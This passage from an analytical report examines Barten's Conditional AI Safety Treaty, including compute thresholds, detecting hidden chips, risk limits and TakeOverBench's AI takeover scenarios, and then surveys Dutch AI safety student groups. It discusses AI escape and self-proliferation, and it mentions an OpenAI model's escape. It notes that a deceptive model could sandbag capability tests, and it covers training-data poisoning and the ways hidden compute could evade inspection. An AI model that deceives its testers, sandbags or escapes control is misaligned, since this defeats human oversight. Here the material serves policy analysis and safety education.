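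AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would judge when that point had come. Barten chose them because they knew how to evaluate models and were independent of the companies. He wrongly listed China among the countries that had one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) later explained that China had no official institute, though five Chinese organisations did similar work between them.

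Barten expected self-interest to lead the most powerful signatories to check on each other and to keep other countries from building uncontrollable AI. Existing models would remain legal, as would systems built for a single task, such as climate modelling or finding medicines. Developers could also build more general AI if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of it was below, say, 0.002% a year.

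Barten justified exempting existing models by stating that all current AI was "far below loss of control level". He cited no test for this, and the statement applies at most to models that existed in November 2024.

In May 2025 Barten presented the treaty in the South China Morning Post as a solution to two problems, coordination and timing. The United States and China may each refuse to regulate alone for fear that the other will pull ahead, but could accept limits that bind both. He wanted China to join the international network of institutes. After a deal, the two countries would govern computing power on equal terms, replacing the hardware controls that the United States had imposed unilaterally.

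Nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Some executives and academics expected it in two or three years, while sceptics thought it could take a decade. A conditional treaty would not require them to agree, because a government that considers AGI distant would not expect the halt to affect it for years.

This is a clever feature, but it mostly makes the treaty easier to sign. Once AI reached the limit, the next model would be worth more than any before it, so both governments would be most tempted to cheat then. The hosts of London Futurists raised this dilemma in their episode with Barten, adding that cheating may be hard to detect. Inspections would also have to begin well before any halt, so even a sceptical government would give up some secrecy from the start.

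### The compute threshold

Scholefield and colleagues worked out the treaty in more detail in March 2025, after reviewing proposals published since 2023. Most of these proposals use a compute threshold, which is the amount of training computation, in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which rules apply. They use computation because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because regulators can count chips more easily than they can measure how dangerous a model is.

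The four main thresholds in the review come from the campaigners Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil; Tolga Bilge, who drafted his own treaty; Robert Trager and colleagues; and PauseAI. The highest is 10,000 times the lowest. The last column of the table converts the thresholds into H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. The conversion assumes that a chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, or roughly 10²¹ a month.

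| Proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | 1 |
| Bilge | 10²³ | 100 |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | 10,000 |

For comparison, the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

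The proposals also differ in how they treat training above their compute thresholds. Miotti and Wasil proposed a ban in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Trager and colleagues would require a licence. Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP, and would prohibit everything above 2.5 × 10²⁵. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a 2025 plan by Miotti and others would prohibit training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a million times the cap he had proposed in 2023, and require licences from 10²⁵.

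Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes set the threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it, and they recommend no number themselves. Government testers would have access to the inner workings of any model above the threshold. They would evaluate it at intervals during development and try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's information security, risk management and safety culture. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computation each one used. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or misuse, the country concerned would have to pause the model's development. Ideally the rules would cover military as well as civilian models, and they would make no exception for an international laboratory.

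The security audits and the rules for cloud companies are the paper's most practical recommendations because governments could introduce them without waiting for a treaty.

### Finding hidden chips

Scholefield and colleagues suggested verifying compliance through on-site inspections and by monitoring chip sales, customs data and electricity use. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten asked at what data centre size such methods stop working. They are fairly optimistic about chips inspectors know about, since an operator can cut the power to a whole facility, and about new chips, since a few companies control the supply chain. Existing chips that a country has not declared are harder to deal with.

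A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment large enough to be visible in satellite images, while one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In the satellite study behind their estimate, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. They concluded that inspectors could find most facilities with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody was trying to hide them, but a hidden facility with up to 100,000 might escape notice. Roughly a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips may be impossible to trace to an owner.

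Of the four thresholds in the table, only PauseAI's is high enough to enforce by searching for buildings, and only barely, since a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would exceed it in ten months. To enforce the lower thresholds, inspectors would need to account for almost every chip.

Otto and Koopmanschap (2026), in *Is a pause enforceable?*, called the result good news for a pause, which seemed enforceable as long as dangerous training needs more than about 10,000 H100s. But better algorithms keep reducing that need, so a pause would become harder to enforce each year. This weakens Barten's August 2023 argument, which required governments to keep control for as long as necessary. A LessWrong reader of the paper also pointed out that inspectors have a harder job if companies may keep using existing models, which the conditional treaty would allow.

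### A risk of one in 50,000

Under the limit of 0.002% a year, which Barten offered only as an example, developers would have to show that each system had at most a one in 50,000 chance of causing a loss of control in a year. If ten systems ran at that limit for 20 years and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one loss of control would be 1 − (1 − 0.00002)²⁰⁰, or about 0.4%. With a hundred systems over 50 years, it would be almost 10%. A regulator would therefore have to limit the number of systems as well as the risk of each.

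Barten described 0.002% as the risk that society accepts for nuclear reactors. The 2025 paper instead cites the American regulator's goal of less than one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years, or 0.01% a year per reactor, which is five times as high. Reactor accidents are also a poor guide to the right limit for AI, since a damaged core may hurt nobody outside the plant, while losing control of AI could kill everyone.

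No developer could show from experience that the risk is so small. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 50,000 per year would take about 150,000 system-years of operation, even with no failures. Nuclear engineers avoid this problem by calculating the risk of an accident from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but nobody has comparable figures for a neural network.

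Britain's institute has itself stated that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues report that a changed prompt can significantly alter a model's results, and that nobody can anticipate every way in which AI might cause harm. They propose a safety case instead, a structured argument in which the developer identifies hazards and presents evidence that the risk is low enough. For now, developers can argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model has the ability, they may eventually need mathematical proofs, which don't exist yet.

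With evidence this weak, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof, which the paper leaves ambiguous. Its recommendations require developers to convince the institutes that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but require countries to pause the model only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. An institute that is unsure could cite either rule. If developers must prove safety to the 0.002% standard, no highly capable general model could pass, and the treaty would become a pause as soon as AI met the treaty's condition. The institutes might never stop a model if they had to prove it was dangerous.

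### Who decides when to halt

Barten shared the article on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (Otto, 2024). Within minutes, a reader called harfe objected that it was clickbait to announce a solution and then leave the crucial details to the institutes. Barten answered that TIME had chosen the title, and he replaced it on the forum. He still believed a solution existed, but said the Observatory was only outlining it and others would have to fill in a lot, including when to pause.

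This is a reasonable defence of a short article, since someone has to make the judgement and treaties often leave technical limits to expert bodies. But the institutes have no agreed measure of how close AI is to loss of control, whereas reactor inspectors know what a damaged core is. The institutes also belong to rival governments, and Barten did not explain whose judgement would prevail if the American institute considered a Chinese model too dangerous and its Chinese counterpart disagreed. Twenty months later, Koopmanschap and Barten still left open who would run the control system, what would trigger a response to a violation and how countries would settle disputes.

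Barten has since become less enthusiastic about evaluations. In a LessWrong comment, probably from early 2026, he agreed that the people working on them should have done something more useful, and called the quality of evaluations "not a crux for regulation", unlike awareness and political support. He may be right that getting a treaty signed doesn't hinge on good evaluations, but once signed, his own treaty would depend on them more than on anything else.

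### Tracking the danger

Some of the Observatory's work in 2026 could help the institutes with their decision. Otto's *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* (2026) describes the Observatory's joint site with PauseAI, which collects leading models' scores on existing tests of dangerous capabilities. The capabilities come from a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues, and include hacking, persuasion, long-term planning and self-proliferation (an AI's ability to escape and sustain itself elsewhere). The paper also lists deception, but the site shows no test for it. This is a serious omission, because a deceptive model could deliberately do badly on the other tests.

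TakeOverBench links the capabilities to four scenarios, in which AI takes over with weapons of mass destruction, through persuasion and manipulation, by improving itself, or through collusion between AI systems in powerful positions. The self-improvement scenario needs only one capability, AI development. The page *AI takes over by self-improving* claims that such a takeover becomes possible once AI has this capability, but gives no score at which that happens.

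Around April 2026, the best scores on TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page ranged from 12% for long-term planning to 85% for situational awareness, which includes recognising when someone is testing the model. Three of the nine scores were 13 months old, so the site probably understated what the newest models could do.

Jamie Harris, a forum reader, asked what the percentages meant and whether 100% implied a takeover. Barten said it did not, because nobody knows what level of capability would make a takeover possible. Thomas Kwa of METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, criticised the planning scale. A score of 100% stood for tasks that take a human expert eight hours, but METR's initial guess at a warning level was 40 hours. The makers switched to 40 hours within a week, which divided every planning score by five. The 12% above would have been 60% on the original scale, so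 the score does not measure how close a disaster is.

Researchers also disagree about how AI would cause a catastrophe. *Solving the Right Problem*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, is a systematic review of threat models, which describe the steps by which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The team searches academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, and asks experts what it has missed. In later stages, it hopes to identify the main disagreements.

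The Observatory's *Open internship position + call for collaborations* distinguishes several scenarios, including a takeover by a self-improving AI, which Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom fear, and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence little by little. The difference matters for the treaty because tests of individual models might give warning of a sudden takeover, but people could lose influence gradually without any single model crossing a threshold. Otto (2025), in *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, acknowledged that the treaty did not cover gradual disempowerment and suggested that a broader framework convention might.

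### Halting now or later

PauseAI still wants a halt now. Barten wrote in 2024 that he was proposing something milder because many people considered an immediate halt politically unacceptable, given that AGI might be a long way off and AI could do a lot of good in the meantime. But in the same article he warned that one more breakthrough might make it possible to train AGI within a few months. The institutes would then have only those months to notice the danger, agree on it and act. An immediate halt would avoid this time pressure and give inspectors a simpler rule to enforce, though it would also stop useful models that might have been safe.

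Barten would accept either proposal. He wrote in the discussion on LessWrong that he would happily sign up for an unconditional pause, but that there was "no appetite for either". So the milder proposal has not yet gained the political support it was mainly meant to attract. Barten has not named any government that has taken up the treaty.

Conditions have also become less favourable in some ways. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The treaty would need both institutes to have a say over training, which neither had even before it was renamed. A reader of the March 2025 paper said that the United States and China saw each other as strategic competitors and had recently become less willing to bind themselves. Barten's article in TIME had expressed some hope in Trump, but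 another reader objected that the people around Trump who took AGI seriously mostly wanted America to build it before China. Barten did not disagree, though he thought recognising AGI's power is often a first step towards worrying about it.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is pessimistic too, but says that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. The models have changed since Barten called them far below the level of loss of control. The OpenAI model's escape does not prove that AI is now too close to that level. But if the treaty were in force, the institutes would have to decide whether it is, and they still have no agreed way to do so.

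## AI Safety Amsterdam and the Dutch groups around it

AI Safety Amsterdam tries to train people who can examine an AI model and judge what it might do. The institutes in Barten's treaty would need such people. The group describes its mission on its home page as reducing "the catastrophic risks posed by advanced artificial intelligence", which is broader than preventing extinction. Apart from an article in a university newspaper, almost all public information about its work comes from the group itself and its partners.

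### A fast start and a revival

Several doctoral students at the University of Amsterdam founded the group in September 2023 as the AI Safety Initiative Amsterdam, according to *Initiative for safe Artificial Intelligence at UvA marks 1 year anniversary* (Stoop, 2024), an article in the university newspaper Folia. Co-founder Leonard Bereska described the rapid progress of language models and a public letter warning that AI could endanger humanity as a "wake-up call". Some of the university's researchers had signed the letter.

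In its first month, the group hosted the Amsterdam audience for a video talk by OpenAI researchers on AI and existential risk. Leiden University's *Live Q&A* (2023) advertised the event in The Hague too. *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum* (HenningB and Herbert, 2023) put attendance in Amsterdam, Delft, Eindhoven and Groningen at over 1,500.

A month later Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical AI safety research at the American funder Open Philanthropy, gave a talk for the group. A panel followed with three professors and Tim Bakker, the doctoral student who had also spoken at the Observatory's first debate. The slides for the Amsterdam AI Safety Initiative's *Panel Discussion* (2023) list ELLIS, a European network of AI research centres, as the sponsor.

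Bereska told Stoop that by September 2024 the group had grown from a handful of researchers to 60 students and doctoral students. He had personally asked lecturers to make room for AI safety in their courses, and was surprised at how willing they were. He, Bakker and Leon Lang prepared lectures on the safety of large language models for the foundation models course in the AI master's programme. These lectures may have mattered more than the group's growth, because lectures in a regular course reach students who would not join a safety group.

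The group then seems to have lapsed. EA Netherlands, the national effective altruism organisation, reports that a marketing professional took its introductory course, helped restart an Amsterdam group a few months later, and is now one of the group's directors. EA Netherlands doesn't name the group, but the technical and governance courses it mentions match those of AI Safety Amsterdam. The revival probably happened in 2025.

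AI Safety Amsterdam's *About us* lists Andreea Ioana Chivu as director, responsible for operations, with Julia Belloni and Ana Paula Castillo as co-directors for research and communication. Their adviser, Patrik Bartak, used to help coordinate the AI safety group in Delft. The group describes itself as affiliated with the University of Amsterdam, and its website shows pictures of Lab42, a university building at the Amsterdam Science Park that houses researchers and companies. Bereska had his office there. The group's description of itself doesn't mention its legal form, budget or current funders. The only financial support on record is the sponsorship from ELLIS in 2023.

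### Thirty hours of AI safety

AI Safety Amsterdam's main activities are now two courses, one on technical AI safety and one on governance. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that prepares people for work on AI safety, writes the curriculum, and members of the Amsterdam group lead the sessions. People could sign up as participants or facilitators until 22 February, probably in 2026. The announcement mentioned no entry requirements.

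BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* describes the online version of the technical course, which takes about five hours a week for six weeks. Participants spend two to three hours a week reading and writing, then discuss the material for two hours with about eight others and a facilitator. The Amsterdam timetable may differ. The University of Amsterdam's *Local AI Initiatives* mentions a final project.

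The course begins with why advanced AI is hard to make safe and then turns to training, according to *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer's account of taking it online. Another participant's notes, *Technical AI Safety*, list the methods participants studied in 2025: removing dangerous material from the training data, using people's ratings of answers to steer a model, and having a model follow a written set of principles. Participants also read Anthropic research showing that a small amount of poisoned data can affect a model of any size.

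The course then covers ways to detect danger in a finished model. Participants learn why ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to a model's worst behaviour, how a model might deceive its testers, and how researchers look inside it. The later units cover how to limit the harm from models that remain unsafe and how participants can start to contribute. The software engineer changed what he or she was working on after the unit on looking inside models. But the engineer is only one enthusiastic graduate of the online course, and nobody has published what the Amsterdam participants did afterwards.

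The governance course covers regulation, policy and the ethics of using AI. AI Safety Amsterdam has not published the length of this course or attendance figures for either course.

Thirty hours is enough time to learn the main arguments but far too little to become a researcher. In November 2023, Dutch organisers HenningB and Herbert had already found plenty of interest in introductory courses, but few projects, senior mentors or jobs for the people who finished them.

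### Looking inside neural networks

AI Safety Amsterdam's *Research Hub* offers course graduates and other students a way into research. A student can join an existing group or propose a project, and the organisers look for a supervisor. Doctoral students, professors and industry researchers can offer to supervise. So far the hub lists one supervisor, Leon Eshuijs, who seems to have taken over the research group from Bereska.

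In that group, a few master's students work on mechanistic interpretability, which means working out the algorithms inside a trained neural network. One obstacle, as Bereska (2023) explained to other AI researchers, is that a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers try to separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the first network's activations *h* into a list of features *a*, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list as *h′*. It learns by minimising

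‖h − h′‖² + α‖a‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises active features, so that only a few are active at a time, and α sets the balance between the two. If the method works, each feature corresponds to one concept, and a researcher can see which concepts the model is using.

The hub lists only one research output, the interpretability work, and marks it "in progress". No paper, thesis or job is on record as a product of the group. The closest candidates are nine of the 19 student projects that Bereska lists in *academic*, his record of teaching and supervision. They concern the inner workings of neural networks or the behaviour of language models, and include a thesis on how language models represent truth and a project that applied sparse autoencoders to a model of the board game Othello. All nine began in November 2023 or later, after he had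 co-founded the group. But he doesn't credit any of them to it, and he might have supervised them anyway, since interpretability was also the subject of his doctorate.

The record of other activities is patchy. Bereska helped organise reading groups on the safety of AGI from January to March 2024, and the group ran a pilot hackathon in November 2023. It now advertises talks, discussion groups, hackathons, thesis supervision and a weekly lunch. According to the university's page, the group wants to set up weekly discussions, social evenings every two weeks and joint events with other universities, but some of these may never have happened.

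### Groups in other cities

Amsterdam was a small part of the Dutch student movement in November 2023, when HenningB and Herbert collected figures from organisers in five cities.

| City | Completed an introductory AI safety course | Attended a hackathon |
|---|---|---|
| Delft | 48 | 55 |
| Groningen | 40 | 7 |
| Utrecht | 35 | 0 |
| Amsterdam | 20 | 6 |
| Tilburg | 19 | 6 |

The Amsterdam group was two months old, so some of its 20 graduates had probably started a course before the group existed. Eindhoven and Tilburg also had groups, and Tilburg's focused on governance.

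The Amsterdam initiative is now formally connected to groups in Groningen and Utrecht through Safe AI Netherlands, whose director, Alexander Müller, includes it among the chapters he coordinates. Müller also co-wrote a paper testing whether AI agents break European law. His organisation started in Groningen and reports more than 100 course participants, four research supervisors, and papers at NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine learning conferences. It doesn't say how much of this work took place in Amsterdam, but the Groningen group shows that Dutch students can go from an introductory course to published research.

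Utrecht's chapter teaches a more technical course. Participants must complete programming exercises and attend in person to get a certificate. Sixteen people registered for SAIN Utrecht's *AI Safety Technical Course 4* session. AI Safety Utrecht's *AISU Safety Research Talk*, given by an Anthropic researcher, drew 62 people, according to its event page.

Effective altruism helped several of these groups get started. *Updates from the Dutch EA community* reports that student effective altruists in Utrecht launched an AI safety group, and EA Netherlands incubated at least one such group. EA Netherlands also supports about 16 local effective altruism groups and runs a shared office in Amsterdam with eight desks. Some people who work there have received money from funders of effective altruist projects. EA Netherlands names the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund among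 these funders, and both have also supported the Observatory.

EA Netherlands also held three co-working days for people in AI safety in 2025. Total attendance was 44, and only 9% of attendees were new to effective altruism. EA Netherlands concluded that the days helped existing members coordinate but did little to reach outsiders.

Its best evidence for training is a set of anonymous career stories. One computer science graduate volunteered with a local AI safety group, heard a talk at a national retreat, won a policy fellowship and then got a research job at a European policy organisation. A mathematics graduate found an internship through a WhatsApp group and later became a full-time AI safety researcher. EA Netherlands chose these stories as illustrations, so they show that such careers are possible, but not how common they are. It doesn't connect either person with AI Safety Amsterdam.

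Some people in Amsterdam study AI safety outside these organisations. AI Spring Amsterdam is a reading group whose six listed participants include four students or graduates of the Vrije Universiteit, the city's other large university. Each week they meet over coffee for 60 to 90 minutes to discuss one paper and one companion piece, and a different member leads each time. Safety is the theme one week in four, and the other weeks cover classic papers, the latest methods and a free topic. The group mentions no link with AI Safety Amsterdam.

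### PauseAI and the Observatory

PauseAI also began in the Netherlands. Joep Meindertsma, who had run a Dutch IT company, put his job on hold and founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. Its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. In 2025 PauseAI reported over 600 members, chapters in 13 countries and a grant from the Future of Life Institute.

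The Observatory has worked with PauseAI far more than with any student group. Barten and Meindertsma co-wrote an article for TIME, Meindertsma sat on the panel at the second Amsterdam debate, and the two organisations later built TakeOverBench. The Observatory also hosted an evening, announced in Pakhuis de Zwijger's *PauseAI's Joep Meindertsma*, where Meindertsma explained how worried people could become activists.

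There is no public record of a joint project between the Observatory and AI Safety Amsterdam. They share a speaker, Bakker, and both took part, with PauseAI and student groups from other cities, in a national forum that began in the autumn of 2023. The forum's members agreed to try three activities for people who had finished a course, to write a plan for approaching academics, and to organise a national event for at least 200 people. After the second meeting, HenningB and Herbert reported that nobody had time for these plans and that the forum would probably just share information.

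### Researchers or voters

Supporters of training argue that the field needs more researchers before AI becomes more capable than people, because nobody yet knows how to control such AI. Bereska told Stoop in 2024 that AGI by 2027 was "not unlikely", and that educating the next generation was therefore crucial. His forecast makes training look slow, because a student who started a two-year master's degree when he said this would have finished in 2026, with little time left to become an independent researcher. Training would be more useful if AGI arrived later.

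Campaigners think research will not help much if governments let companies ignore it. Barten blamed low public awareness for the failure of laws such as SB-1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced models, and asked, "Why solve a problem one does not see in the first place?" The bill is a weak example, because California's legislature passed it before the governor vetoed it, so most legislators evidently did see a problem.

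The two methods can also help each other. The organisers in the 2023 forum, most of whom ran courses, said a lack of activism and public awareness was among their obstacles. That November, Bereska told AI researchers that a public scare might threaten their jobs and that alignment research could offer "an escape". If he was right, successful campaigning would send more applicants to groups like his.

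Both methods carry risks. Bereska acknowledged that safety researchers may need to work with models that can mislead people, and compared this to research that makes viruses more dangerous. Campaigners cannot control who takes up their message. In April 2026, someone tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported that the suspect had been active on PauseAI's chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. His activity on the server does not show that the group's message led to the attack.

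Like the Observatory, student groups have had to answer the complaint that talk of extinction neglects the harm AI already does. The AI Safety Initiative Groningen (AISIG) acknowledges the complaint but says it covers both, partly because present harms could contribute to a later catastrophe. AISIG's *Courses* explains that in the 2024–2025 academic year the group replaced its introductory course with a broader one that includes malicious use, accidents and people's growing dependence on AI. In Amsterdam, the 2023 panel discussed bias and the concentration of power alongside an AI takeover. It is easier to cover all these topics in a course or a long evening than in an op-ed, where the writer has to choose what to put first.
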